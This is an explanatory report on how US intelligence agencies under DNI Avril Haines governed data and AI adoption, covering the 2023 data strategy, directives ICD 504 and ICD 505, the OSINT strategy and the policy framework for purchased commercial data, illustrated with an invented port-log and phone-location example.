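# Avril Haines on the intelligence community's adoption of artificial intelligence

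## Haines's role and the 2023 data strategy

Avril Haines was US Director of National Intelligence (DNI) from January 2021 to January 2025. During her tenure, American intelligence agencies moved from AI pilot projects to common rules for AI. The DNI coordinates the intelligence community (IC), the 18 government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency. Official documents call each one an "IC element". Congress created the post of DNI in 2004, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to make these organisations share information and work together. The DNI's staff is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

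A DNI sets common policy through Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs), numbered orders that bind every element of the intelligence community. ODNI's *ICD 2005-1* made these directives the director's main policy instrument. A DNI can use one to require each agency to appoint a particular official or label its data in a standard way. But she cannot run the agencies, because most of them belong to other departments, above all the Department of Defense, and take their daily orders there. Their money also comes through two programs. For fiscal year 2026 the administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program and $33.6 billion for the Military Intelligence Program, according to a 2026 essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet. So a DNI can write the rules for a shared AI tool, but she depends on the agencies to install and use it.

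Haines had previously been deputy director of the CIA and then deputy national security advisor to President Obama. She inherited an AI programme, Augmenting Intelligence Using Machines (AIM), whose strategy ODNI made public in 2019. (ODNI's *Vision for the IC Information Environment* (2024), a later IT roadmap, dates the strategy to March 2018.) AIM was a plan to use AI to help officers deal with more data than they could read, and it continued under Haines. In July 2023 AIM's director, Rachel Grunspan, said the IC was working towards an "AI-first IC", in which everyone from leaders to line staff would look for ways to use AI in all parts of the job, the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

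*Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* (2021), a report by a task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, came out the month Haines took office. It lists her as one of two co-chairs, but according to a note in the report, she stepped down and left the task force at the end of July 2020, when it had published only two of its three interim papers. The remaining members concluded that culture, more than technology, held back innovation in the IC, and that the IC entered 2021 "flatly behind the technology curve". Their main recommendations, addressed to the incoming DNI, included a technology investment fund and a board to build ties with technology companies. The report is good evidence of the advice waiting for Haines, but it doesn't show what she thought of it.

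### What the strategy asked for

ODNI released the IC Data Strategy 2023–2025 on July 18, 2023. Haines wrote the foreword, but Lori Wade, the IC chief data officer at ODNI, and her counterparts in the IC's elements developed the plan, according to ODNI's announcement, which Intelligence Community News reprinted in *ODNI releases IC data strategy*. In the foreword, quoted by the homeland security site HSToday, Haines wrote that the agencies needed "a common strategy" for using all the data they gather or obtain, and that they had to use it lawfully and consistently with their values. She expected the internet and AI to push the agencies "even further and faster" over the next decade.

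The body of the 2023 data strategy is blunter. It says the IC had not "significantly prioritized" data as an asset and was not fielding data, analytics and AI tools "at the pace and scale required to preserve our decision and intelligence advantage".

This admission was striking in 2023 because much of the remedy was already six years old. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment (IC IE) Data Strategy* for 2017–2021 had called for a central catalogue of all IC datasets and a common method of tagging them, and had promised to "free the data" from the separate systems that held it. ODNI did some of what the plan asked, publishing a shared vocabulary in January 2022, a year into Haines's term. But the 2023 strategy still listed cataloguing, tagging and separating data from the systems that held it as work to be done. Its newer elements were the explicit aim of AI-ready data (data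 labelled, documented and formatted so that software can find and use it without manual preparation) and a promise of annual action plans with milestones and metrics.

The first of the strategy's four focus areas was end-to-end data management. Agencies would write a plan for all the data they collect or acquire, including data they buy. The plan would cover the data from collection to disposal.

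The second area was interoperability and analytics "at speed and scale", which involved moving from what ODNI calls a system-centric architecture to a data-centric one. In a system-centric architecture, data sits inside the application that one agency built for it, and every new tool needs its own connection. In a data-centric architecture, data is kept separate from applications, under common labels and formats, so any authorised tool can read it. An AI system that draws on several agencies' data needs this far more than a human analyst does, because the analyst can ask a colleague what a column heading means.

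The third area was partnerships with companies and universities, including new forms of contract and licence, and the fourth was the workforce. Wade told Federal News Network (*Intel community’s new data strategy looks to lay foundations of AI future*) that every officer, including those working on legal matters and acquisition, would need basic data skills, and that the chief data officers were assessing the agencies' existing data literacy.

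### One record from collection to disposal

The strategy divides the life of data into collection and acquisition, transport, ingestion, curation, exploitation, dissemination and disposal. To illustrate these stages with an invented example, suppose an IC element is about to obtain a foreign port's berthing log. One line records that a cargo ship, the *Halden Star*, arrived on "04/03" at 02:40 and left before dawn without unloading.

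Under the old arrangement, the team that obtained the log stores the file in its own system. An analyst at another agency who is tracking the same ship does not know the log exists. If she hears of it, she asks for a copy, works out the abbreviations and reformats the columns by hand, and the next analyst repeats the same work.

Preparing AI-ready data starts before the log arrives. *The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022), ODNI's shared vocabulary, says a data management plan typically covers what the data is, the agency's authority to collect it, who may have access and how the agency will preserve it. When the agency collects the log, it vets the source, checks the log's quality and looks for personal details, such as crew names, that it should filter out or protect. It then transports the log to the networks where analysts work.

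The next step is ingestion, which the lexicon defines as extraction, conditioning and storage. Software extracts the line from the file. It converts "04/03" into a standard date, 4 March, and the local time into universal time. It matches the ship's name to a registration number that stays the same even if the ship is renamed, and attaches tags for source, classification and permitted use.

Curation keeps the record usable. If the *Halden Star* changes its name in June, the new name is added to the record, and a search for either name finds it. In exploitation, an AI tool can match the log with satellite positions, because both now use the same clock and ship number, and flag a night stop that no cargo explains. The analyst can trace the flag back to the original line, and she needs to, because she is responsible for the judgment under the IC's analytic standards. When she shares her report,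 the tags show which partners may see the underlying record. In disposal, the agency deletes or archives the line when the retention period ends. The catalogue helps the agency find the copies, but deletion does not undo the record's influence on any model already trained on it.

In an interview that Perez reported for MeriTalk, Stacey Dixon, Haines's principal deputy, said data "needs to be conditioned, it needs to be tagged" before AI can use it. She added that the IC was also going back over older data to make it more useful for current tools.

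The strategy's most concrete target is for ingestion. Automated preparation and labelling should cut the time needed to take in a new dataset "from weeks, to days, to hours, and to minutes", which GovExec's *Get serious about data, US intelligence leaders tell agencies* shortened to days to minutes. In the example, automation saves the time someone would have spent reading column headings and converting dates. The other steps take as long as before, so a log ingested in minutes can still wait weeks for a lawyer to decide who may search it. The target is worth meeting only if quality checks keep up, because faster ingestion also multiplies mistakes. Software set to read American dates would wrongly load "04/03" as April 3, and would repeat the error with every ambiguous date in the log before anyone noticed.

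### From strategy to directive

Agencies can be slow to follow a strategy, but ODNI also issued a binding version, *Intelligence Community Data Management* (ICD 504). Wade was already describing a new directive on data management in July 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' index dates ICD 504 to June 7, 2024, about halfway through the period the strategy covered.

ICD 504 makes several of the strategy's aims mandatory. The head of each element must name a chief data officer. Elements must plan for data before they collect it, or within 30 days if the collection was unexpected. They must describe all their data in a shared IC catalogue and automate data management. Once the IC's chief data officer has set common tags, elements must apply them to all new data.

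The directive's exceptions matter for AI, though. Elements need to tag older electronic data only "to the extent practicable", and an AI tool would search that data for patterns spanning many years. Especially sensitive data that is exempt from normal discovery can go in a separate catalogue. Element data officers report on their progress "upon request", with no fixed schedule, so the directive does not by itself produce a regular record of which elements have complied.

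### The May 2024 roadmap

A month before the directive, ODNI published its IT roadmap, the *Vision for the IC Information Environment*. Haines signed the opening letter with Adele Merritt, the IC's chief information officer. More than 100 technical leaders from across the IC worked on the recommendations. The five focus areas are data, digital infrastructure, cybersecurity, partnerships, and a combined area for AI and workforce training.

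A fictional scenario runs through the document. An analyst notices that cyberattacks on a NATO ally's military base coincide with economic failures and coordinated protests. She uses AI tools to cross-reference classified and open-source data in the IC's cloud, and combines one agency's exclusive information with that of others. The events turn out to be a campaign to destabilise the ally. Later, her colleagues forecast a ground invasion, work with NATO special forces on intercepted communications, and store the results in AI-ready form for the next user.

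Most of what she does in the scenario depends on data that her tools can reach. But ODNI conceded in the same roadmap, ten months after the data strategy, that too much IC data was "stove-piped" and "not systemically tagged, cataloged, and conditioned". The scenario is best read as a description of a system the IC wanted but did not yet have. The same goes for the roadmap's forecast that AI would cut some analytic tasks from days or weeks to minutes and seconds, for which it gave no supporting measurement.

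The roadmap added a timetable to the strategy. US fiscal year 2026 ran from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026.

| Fiscal year | Data milestones | AI milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | None | Guidance for the whole IC, such as an AI architecture, standards and a policy on use |
| 2026 | Guidance and tools for data management plans; a reference architecture for IC data; guidance, standards and services to make data in sensitive enclaves findable for cleared users | Start of shared AI services, such as a repository of models and training data, with delivery through 2030 |
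| 2027 | Tools and services that let elements join the common data architecture | A list of critical skills for the future IT workforce, AI included |

Data management plans were the strategy's first focus area, but the roadmap set a September 2026 deadline for the guidance and tools to support them, nine months after the strategy's last year ended. By mid-2024, ODNI had in effect accepted that the central parts of the strategy would run late, or at least that 2025 would be spent on groundwork.

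The roadmap did not oblige anyone to meet these dates. According to its introduction, it "is not an implementation plan and does not mandate IC element action". Its purpose was to inform spending decisions over the following five years. Haines endorsed its direction by signing it, but an agency that ignored every milestone in the table would have broken no rule unless ICD 504 or another directive required the same thing.

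### The University of Virginia speech and study

On November 22, 2024, two months before she left office, Haines opened the National Security Data and Policy Institute at the University of Virginia. In *DNI Haines Remarks at National Security Data and Policy Institute Inauguration Ceremony*, Haines (2024) said that the IC's ability to give policymakers useful insights "starts with data". She repeated the main point of her 2023 foreword in almost the same words, saying that technology would push the agencies further and faster and that they had to use what they collect "lawfully and in ways that are consistent with our values".

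She mentioned AI by name only once, when she spoke of a shortage of talent and praised the university for training liberal arts students to work with technology. She also hoped the institute would help the IC prepare its workforce for "the most productive human-machine partnerships". Wade was to lead the IC's side of the work. Haines was speaking at a ceremony and did not describe the data strategy's progress, so her last major statement on the subject is evidence of her priorities but not of results.

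In March 2026 the University of Virginia published a study of the strategy's legal, ethical and policy implications. The summary in *U.S. Intelligence Community Data Policy and AI Risk Matrix* (2026) reports unresolved governance problems throughout the life of intelligence data, which the study ranks by risk. They concern privacy, civil liberties, data integrity and the responsible use of AI. In the invented port log, the crew names would raise privacy and civil liberties issues, the misread date would be a data integrity problem, and an AI tool that flagged the *Halden Star* because of that date would raise the issue of responsible use. According to the study, agencies that don't address such problems risk operational setbacks, trouble with compliance and a loss of public trust.

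The university is ODNI's partner through the institute, so this was a friendly review. The 2023 strategy called for agencies to plan for data "with consideration for its ethical and appropriate use". Nearly three years later, after the strategy's period had ended, the university's reviewer still found open questions about such use at every stage.

### Results by the end of 2025

No public evidence confirms that the IC fully met any of the four goals by the end of 2025. The annual action plans were supposed to track results, and Wade said in 2023 that the council of chief data officers would review the second-quarter figures that August, but no scorecard has been made public. Some of the work may well have succeeded, with the results classified.

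The available evidence mostly shows that rules and institutions exist. ICD 504 made data management plans compulsory, and ODNI still listed it among its directives in July 2026, but the number of datasets with a plan is unknown. For interoperability, ODNI was developing the shared catalogue in 2023, and the 2024 directive required elements to use it. The wider change of architecture was unfinished late in Haines's term, when GovCIO Media & Research's *DoDIIS 2024*, a report from a defence intelligence conference, described Wade as still working to shift the IC from system-centric to data-centric operations. No measurements of ingestion times have been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether they fell from weeks to minutes. The Virginia institute is a visible product of the partnership goal. The directive also requires workforce training, but no figures on the training's effect are public.

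The roadmap's one AI milestone for fiscal year 2025, common guidance, appears to have been partly met. A directive on AI came out in January 2025, in Haines's last days in office. But in March 2026 ODNI was still "developing the policy framework, governance, and standards" for faster AI adoption, according to its release *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026). The release lists technology results from the first year of Haines's successor, Tulsi Gabbard. It does not mention the data strategy, but this proves little because its subject was cybersecurity.

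No successor strategy for 2026 onwards is publicly known, though an internal one could exist. The post of IC chief data officer is secure because federal law requires the DNI to fill it (PolicyRisk, *Intelligence Community Chief Data Officer*). Wade has left the post for the CIA, a move Collins (2026) reported in January 2026 in *Former ODNI Data Chief Lori Wade Joins CIA as Chief Learning Officer*. The Cipher Brief essay, written for the next DNI, still listed modernising data architectures among the questions to settle.

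ODNI's leadership changed twice more that summer. Gabbard resigned in late May, Bill Pulte took over as acting director, and the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton on July 28, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Senate confirms Jay Clayton as new intelligence chief* (2026). Pulte cut ODNI's staff while acting director, according to DiMolfetta's *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s next intelligence director* (2026), so the office that would have to write a new data strategy is now smaller.

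## Open-source material, purchased data and private technology

The data strategy covered how agencies should prepare data for AI. In their March 2024 strategy for open-source intelligence (OSINT), ODNI and the CIA said that OSINT should lead the IC in testing generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content on request. OSINT draws only on publicly or commercially available information, such as news reports, social media posts and satellite pictures that companies sell. Haines and the CIA's director, William Burns, signed the OSINT strategy, Federal News Network reported. The CIA's director manages OSINT for the whole IC, and an OSINT executive on Haines's staff helps develop the policy.

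### Open-source work as a testing ground

ODNI titled the 2024 strategy *The INT of First Resort*. "INT" is agency shorthand for a type of intelligence, and the title means agencies should check open sources before they use a spy or a satellite.

The strategy has four goals. Agencies would coordinate their purchases of open-source data and list the data in a shared catalogue to avoid buying the same data twice. They would plan collection together, starting with a survey of the priority questions that open sources leave unanswered. They would develop new tools with companies and universities, and they would train officers to common standards. Duplicate buying remained a concern after Haines left. A House intelligence bill in the 119th U.S. Congress, which began in January 2025, included a requirement that defence intelligence agencies avoid it.

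OSINT suits early tests of generative AI because the material is not secret. An agency can try a company's chatbot on newspaper articles but not on classified cables. ODNI wrote that unclassified systems present "fewer risks and barriers than classified networks". It also expected generative AI to help with the volume of text by summarising it quickly and picking out common themes.

The strategy lists "inaccuracies and hallucinations" among the risks of generative AI. A hallucination is an invented answer that the model presents as fact. ODNI also warned about the provenance and validity of open-source information itself. In the earlier example of the *Halden Star*, a model summarising 300 local news stories might state that the ship unloaded weapons when no story mentions any. An analyst can catch that error by checking the stories. But if a hostile government planted one of them, even an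 accurate summary would mislead her, so she also has to ask who published each story and why.

The strategy calls for new training and methods to deal with these risks, but it sets no error rate that a tool must meet. A later ODNI standard covers part of the problem. According to MeriTalk, it explains how officers should cite AI-generated material and describe a source's credibility, and it urges agencies to limit the sharing of unevaluated open-source data.

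Outside commentary focused mostly on how much the strategy left open. CSIS's *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right* praised "a strong plan and a clear vision", while The Record's *ODNI releases new open-source intelligence strategy with limited details* noted that the six-page text gave few specifics. Both assessments are fair. The strategy leaves deadlines and numerical targets to an action plan. The agencies also had little experience to draw on. According to The Washington Times (2024), the CIA's AI chief, Lakshmi Raman, said in July 2023 that the agency was still exploring and experimenting with large language models.

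Unclassified systems also have risks. In November 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a breach of one such system. A person familiar with the matter said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems.

In January 2023, Haines also spoke about using AI to help review classified records for release. A model could sort old files by how likely they are to contain something that still needs protection, and people would decide what to release. Wrongly releasing a secret is much worse than wrongly withholding a harmless page, because a reviewer can release the page later but nobody can take back a published secret. A tool whose judgments almost always match those of human reviewers could therefore still be unsafe to use alone.

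### The framework for purchased data

Commercially available information (CAI) is the kind of data that companies sell to the public or to private customers, such as phone location records from data brokers. At her confirmation hearing, Haines first promised to evaluate the IC's use of it, according to CBS News. A panel report, finished in January 2022 and released by ODNI in June 2023, called such data "increasingly powerful for intelligence and increasingly sensitive for individual privacy and civil liberties". Agencies often bought CAI without policies to protect sensitive information and did not track their purchases, according to Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community’s Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*.

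Haines's answer was ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), which ODNI (2024) released on May 8, 2024. IC elements had until August to adopt it. Nine principles apply to all purchased data:

- An agency needs a lawful basis and a real mission or administrative need.
- It must consider privacy and civil liberties in good time.
- It must make reasonable efforts to find out where the data came from.
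- It must check the data's quality, including any bias.
- It may not use the data to disadvantage people for their ethnicity, race, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation or religion, or to act against someone solely for exercising constitutional rights.
- It must match its safeguards to the sensitivity of the data.
- It must review its holdings and any new uses periodically.
- It should share its documentation with other agencies where practicable.
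- The IC must be appropriately open with the public and its overseers about its policies.

Stricter rules apply to "Sensitive CAI". This is data that an agency buys, or gets free though it is normally sold, and expects to contain either a "substantial volume" of information that can identify US persons or more than a trivial amount of especially revealing data. The legal term "US persons" covers citizens and permanent residents. Especially revealing data includes a person's health, finances, religion and political opinions, as well as activities that show their "pattern of life" over time. Newspapers, books and public records are exempt.

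### A phone-location file, step by step

Suppose an agency wants to know who visited the *Halden Star* during its night stop. A broker offers six months of location records from 50,000 phones seen near the port. The file has no names, but each phone keeps the same code number throughout. About 1,500 of the phones belong to Americans, some of whom have since gone home.

The agency first decides whether the file is sensitive. Under the framework, a phone's location over an extended period counts as personal information if other available data can identify the owner. A phone that is at the same house in Ohio every night meets that test. It is unclear whether 1,500 phones amount to a "substantial volume", because the framework gives no number. But six months of movements also show a pattern of life, and any more than a trivial amount of that data is enough to make the file sensitive. The agency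 therefore has to work through eight points before buying it.

| What the agency assesses | What it means for the port file |
|---|---|
| Mission need | Could the file show who met the ship? |
| Legal authority | Do the agency's lawyers agree that it may collect the file for this purpose? |
| Sensitivity | How far can the agency limit its use of the Americans' records? |
| Privacy risk | Could the records expose someone's home, clinic or church? |
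| Privacy techniques | Could the broker remove phones that return to US addresses? |
| Source and quality | Which apps gathered the locations, and whose phones do they miss? |
| Security | Would the broker learn that an intelligence agency is watching this port? |
| Overall balance | Does the likely value outweigh the risks that remain? |

Privacy officials, lawyers and oversight staff take part in the decision, but only "to the extent appropriate given operational security considerations". The purchasing agency may reuse another agency's recent risk assessments of the same data. The purchasing agency's head, or a senior official with written authority, then approves the purchase and records the reasons. In an emergency, the agency can buy the data first and complete these steps promptly afterwards.

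Once it has the file, the agency stores it on an approved system and decides whether its existing safeguards are good enough. If they are not, it must add at least one more. The framework's examples include limiting who may search the data, auditing searches, masking Americans' details and deleting irrelevant results about them. If the agency chooses to require written justification and a senior official's approval for any search aimed at a known American, an analyst can still search for phones at the quay between 02:40 and dawn without special permission. She gets 14, two of them American. She would need approval to search the file for either of those two owners by name or number. Using an AI tool to look for suspicious patterns across all 50,000 phones might count as "data mining", for which the framework also suggests senior approval as a safeguard. An agency that had chosen only to restrict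 access and audit searches would not need either approval.

When the agency that bought the data shares the raw file, it must record which other agencies or foreign partners received it. An IC element that gets a copy must protect it but need not use the same safeguards. The purchasing agency must also plan for the file's disposal, review whether to keep it, and include the purchase in an annual report. ODNI must publish a report every two years.

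Two exemptions could matter for AI developers. An agency may examine a limited sample to decide whether to buy a dataset. It may also use sensitive data purely for research and development without these steps if it notifies ODNI first and a review board oversees the work.

### The dispute over buying without a warrant

Haines defended the framework in December 2024 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. In *A Conversation With Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines*, she offered it as an example of building public trust by publishing the rules for a controversial area. "It still took us over two years to do it," she said. She conceded that "not everybody's happy with what we ended up with", but thought critics could now point to what they disagreed with and discuss it. She also said she found it very hard to judge whether public trust had improved.

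Just Security welcomed the record-keeping but objected that agencies could still buy information that they would otherwise need a warrant, court order or subpoena to obtain. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to get historical location records from phone companies. Agencies have read the ruling as covering only that type of record, and only when the government compels a company to hand it over, which excludes voluntary sales.

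Legislators had raised the same problem before the framework existed. In June 2023 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, called on Congress to "put guardrails around government purchases", according to AlterNet's *'Commercially available data' creates 'dual-edged sword for US government agencies'*. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying certain sensitive data about US persons, including location data. The House passed it 219–199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not.

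The port file supports the critics' main point. The framework does not forbid the purchase at any step, and the agency weighs the risks itself, without a judge. Some of the other criticisms are weaker. Just Security complained that the definition of sensitive data does not expressly list location information, but the framework uses long-term phone location as its example of personal information. Just Security also wrote that agencies may waive the procedures in an emergency, but they may only postpone them.

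ODNI's main justification is that the data is already on the market. The framework notes that foreign adversaries are among the buyers, and says that existing law protects privacy. Just Security anticipated this argument and replied that ODNI, by writing special rules for agencies, had already accepted that the government is not an ordinary customer. That seems right, since a private buyer cannot detain anyone based on the data. But a simple ban would be awkward for the port file, in which 97% of the phones belong to foreigners and the agency may be unable to remove the Americans' data before buying. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, another bill that Just Security discusses, has an exception for such cases, with strict rules on handling the Americans' data afterwards.

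### The framework and the law in 2026

Late in her term, Haines replaced the May framework with a numbered policy memorandum of the same title, *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024). Under its revised oversight rules, agencies now report each year to a team at ODNI that includes its civil liberties officer and general counsel, and the OSINT executive reports annually to Congress. The rules for buying data are almost unchanged, with the same definition of sensitive data, eight assessments and choice of safeguards.

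The memorandum remained in place after Haines left office. ODNI made a technical amendment to it on February 6, 2025, according to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*. In March 2026, ODNI's *Policies* page carried a notice that all IC policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction", but ODNI still listed the memorandum in July.

ODNI published its first public report under these rules in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, called the report short but said it gave new statistics on how much sensitive data the IC buys and disclosed some of the uses and spending. In his view, it widened a transparency gap between the IC and federal law enforcement agencies, which he said should disclose their own purchases. The report is a real result for a framework that critics feared would become a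 box-checking exercise, though publicly counting purchases does not limit them.

Congress has not closed what critics call the data broker loophole. The issue is now tied to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American providers. Agencies do not need Section 702 to buy data, but its renewal gives reformers a bill to amend. The section lapsed on June 12, 2026, although collection continues under a court certification, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). On November 12, more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to close the loophole and opposed adding the renewal to the annual defence bill at the last stage. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters of renewal want to use that bill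 even though the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. As of November 18, the negotiators had not settled the question.

AI has increased the risks of bulk data purchases. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warned that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could use on Americans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) urged Congress to act before AI outpaces the law. An analyst has time to look into 14 phones at a quay, but software could draft a profile of every owner in the file. Staff time used to limit what agencies did with bulk purchases, and the 2024 rules set no fixed limit to replace it.

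### Private technology and the August 2024 speech

The IC depends on companies for AI tools as well as data. Haines argued for closer ties with them on August 27, 2024, at an intelligence conference held by two industry associations, INSA and AFCEA. She recalled that the federal government funded almost all cutting-edge work when she was a physics student. In *DNI Haines' As-Delivered Remarks at 2024 INSA/AFCEA Intelligence and National Security Summit*, Haines (2024) said that over the past 30 years business research and development "has accelerated, while federal investment has largely plateaued". She concluded that companies and privately funded institutions now had skills and knowledge the government needed but lacked.

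Her figures covered research in general, and she mentioned AI only briefly, naming generative AI as an area where American companies maintain a critical advantage. Her argument for partnership is probably stronger for AI than for most fields, since private companies build the leading models. She also favored partnership because some industries now have geopolitical influence of their own and because foreign spies target companies whose security matters to the country.

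The measures she announced were at very different stages:

- ODNI had already set up an Office of Partnership Engagement to support the work and evaluate its success. It had also issued guidance and begun training on "other transaction authority", a more flexible form of contract that Congress had recently expanded.
- IC leaders had agreed to make engagement with companies and universities part of staff evaluations. Pilot courses on emerging technology companies were to start that autumn for the officials who buy technology.
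- Agencies were working on guidance to help contractors get access to secure rooms for classified work, and on ways to share what companies tell them, so that several agencies do not ask the same question.
- Haines had asked for a pilot team to warn companies in priority technology sectors about foreign intelligence threats, and for studies of competitive strength in critical global industries.
- Other plans included an external research council for analysts, a larger exchange programme with private experts, more small-business research contracts, and contracts that would let the whole IC adopt a tool that had worked in one agency.

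Haines told the audience she expected scepticism. "The IC has often tried, and failed, to do this effectively," she said, adding that it had to succeed this time. She thought this attempt would be different because it would not depend on personal relationships that end when someone retires or changes jobs. The staff evaluations fit that aim best, because they would give every officer a lasting reason to deal with outsiders. The shared contracts would matter more for AI, but only if the agencies chose to buy through them.

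## The chief AI officer and the 2025 directive on AI

In early 2024 the IC got its first chief AI officer, an ODNI official who sets AI strategy and rules for all 18 elements. An ODNI spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk (2024) in April that John Beieler had the job. He also remained Haines's top adviser on science and technology. Haines defined the chief AI officer's role in ICD 505, a binding directive on AI that she signed on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office.

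Beieler is a political scientist by training. He told The Washington Times (2024) that early in his career he used machine learning to predict violence in individual Afghan provinces. According to *John Beieler, PhD*, a biography published by ARLIS, he later ran research programmes at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, part of ODNI, on subjects including vulnerabilities in AI. He now directs ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory.

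### Where the post came from

In a law of December 2022, Congress required the head of each IC element to name a senior official to oversee its AI work, and required these officials to meet regularly with the DNI. The older text of the law on GovInfo, the government's publications site, calls each of them an "element lead". The title of chief AI officer came from the White House. In March 2024 its budget office gave federal agencies until May 27 to appoint one, and ODNI confirmed Beieler's appointment a week later.

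ODNI was doing more than complying with the budget office, since a council of the agencies' AI chiefs began meeting before the White House policy came out. When Beieler confirmed his new role, he said the council had already been meeting every two weeks for two months, Federal News Network reported. He said it grew out of a gathering of the agencies' machine-learning specialists more than five years earlier, before Haines took office.

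The 2022 law required a lead in each agency but no chief for the whole IC, and the White House policy covered each agency's own AI. Haines's contribution was probably to put one official above the agency leads and have the council report directly to her. Haines did not explain the choice, so this conclusion rests on the dates and her staff's statements.

### The directive and NSM-25

In December 2023 Congress gave the DNI one year to establish AI policies for the IC. The following August, Beieler told The Washington Times that a directive was in progress. He said its contents, including testing, documentation and civil liberties, were good practice "regardless of [the] political landscape". Haines signed it 26 days after the deadline. The amended text, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ends with her name and the date.

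The directive builds on NSM-25, President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI. Biden had called for such a memorandum in his 2023 executive order on AI, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). FedScoop reported that NSM-25 required the agencies it covered to have a chief AI officer and an AI governance board.

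A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the detailed restrictions. It banned some uses of AI and classed others as "high-impact" because of their risks to national security or human rights, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). Before putting AI to a high-impact use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in a realistic setting, train its operators and arrange human oversight. Agencies also had to list their high-impact uses every year, according to DataGuidance.

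Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued that such rules would speed up adoption because "uncertainty breeds caution". He compared them to early railway safety standards, which he said had let trains run faster. Under ICD 505, the IC must likewise govern AI in order to "accelerate and increase its adoption". The argument is plausible for officials who avoid a tool because they don't know whether they may use it, but less so for those who know what they want to do and must first complete an impact assessment.

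### What the chief AI officer can do

Under ICD 505, the IC chief AI officer advises the DNI, chairs the council, issues standards and guidance, and is accountable for carrying out the directive. The officer sets a common risk framework, which must include at least the restrictions and practices from NSM-25 and its companion document. The officer may add restrictions for the whole IC after consulting the council.

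Agency heads choose their own AI chiefs in coordination with the IC's chief AI officer, and each agency decides which tools to approve for which uses. The directive does not give the IC officer the power to block a particular tool, and ODNI depends on what the agencies tell it.

| Subject | What the agency must do | What ODNI receives |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Document and register each one | An entry in a registry that the IC can search |
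| Audits | Audit its own AI periodically | No routine report |
| Restricted uses | Keep an inventory | The inventory, on request |
| Waivers of minimum practices | Record each one | A report within three days |
| Changes that could seriously harm another agency's work | Give warning | At least 30 days' notice if the change is expected |
| Misuse | Set up reporting procedures | A report "as appropriate" |

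The registry could be the most useful of these measures. If one agency found that a model misread dates in port logs like the one from the *Halden Star*, it could use the registry to see who else had the model. But agencies don't have to register models until the IC officer has designated a registry, and the directive sets no deadline for that. Entries too sensitive for general discovery can go into separate registries.

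Congress had asked for more detail than ICD 505 provides, including a common AI vocabulary, conditions for retraining or retiring a model, and minimum guidelines for tracking which other systems a retired model would affect. The directive defines AI but contains no wider vocabulary. Under the directive, each agency decides how often to test for unexpected changes in performance, and standards for documenting training data are left to the chief data officer. ODNI may have filled these gaps in unpublished guidance.

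### Training data, Americans' data and free tools

An agency may train or fine-tune a model only on synthetic data or on data that it obtained and uses lawfully. ODNI's examples of the relevant law and policy include the Privacy Act, intellectual property law and the framework for purchased data. An agency could therefore train a model on the broker's file of 50,000 phones if it bought and used the file in line with those rules.

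Haines left the harder questions to later guidance. The IC chief AI officer must issue one set of rules for models whose training data may contain Americans' information, purchased data, public material or intellectual property. A second set must cover the use of AI to analyse Americans' information or to produce results that may contain it. If the second set conflicts with the attorney general's existing guidelines on intelligence work, the guidelines prevail. Until the officer issues these rules, agencies must rely on older law that mostly does not address AI. For example, a model might use phone locations to infer an American's religion, even though nobody had recorded that person's religion.

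Most of ICD 505 does not apply to a free public tool, such as a chatbot on a company's website, if the agency uses it on the same terms as everyone else, no IC element has modified it, and the use is otherwise lawful and within policy. The common risk framework still applies, so an analyst could not use a free chatbot for a banned purpose, but the agency does not have to register or audit the chatbot. Agencies may also test a product before deciding whether to buy it, as long as they do not use it in operations.

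An agency might argue that the exemption also covers a free model that it downloads and runs unmodified on a classified network. Congress addressed such models in December 2025, when it told the DNI to apply the IC's AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models hosted in classified environments, according to the current law in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*.

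### How to classify what a model writes

A model can repeat secrets from its training data. The writer of a report can mark it according to the documents she used, but a reader often cannot tell which records shaped a model's answer. ICD 505 therefore bases the marking on the data the model has been exposed to.

Suppose an agency trains a model on three sources about a ship, the *Halden Star*: an unclassified port log, satellite reports marked Secret, and a Top Secret report from an informant in the harbour office, which only a few named officers may read. An analyst asks the model when the ship arrived. The model outputs "02:40 on 4 March", which comes from the log.

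The agency's AI chief must first decide whether the model has a "reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" the classified data. If testers can get it to repeat phrases from the informant's report, it clearly has that potential. The agency then marks the answer Top Secret and adds the informant report's access limits, because the rule requires the highest classification and the tightest controls that apply to any data given to the model. Staff may use a different marking if established classification guidance warrants it, such as a guide that treats arrival times from open port logs as unclassified.

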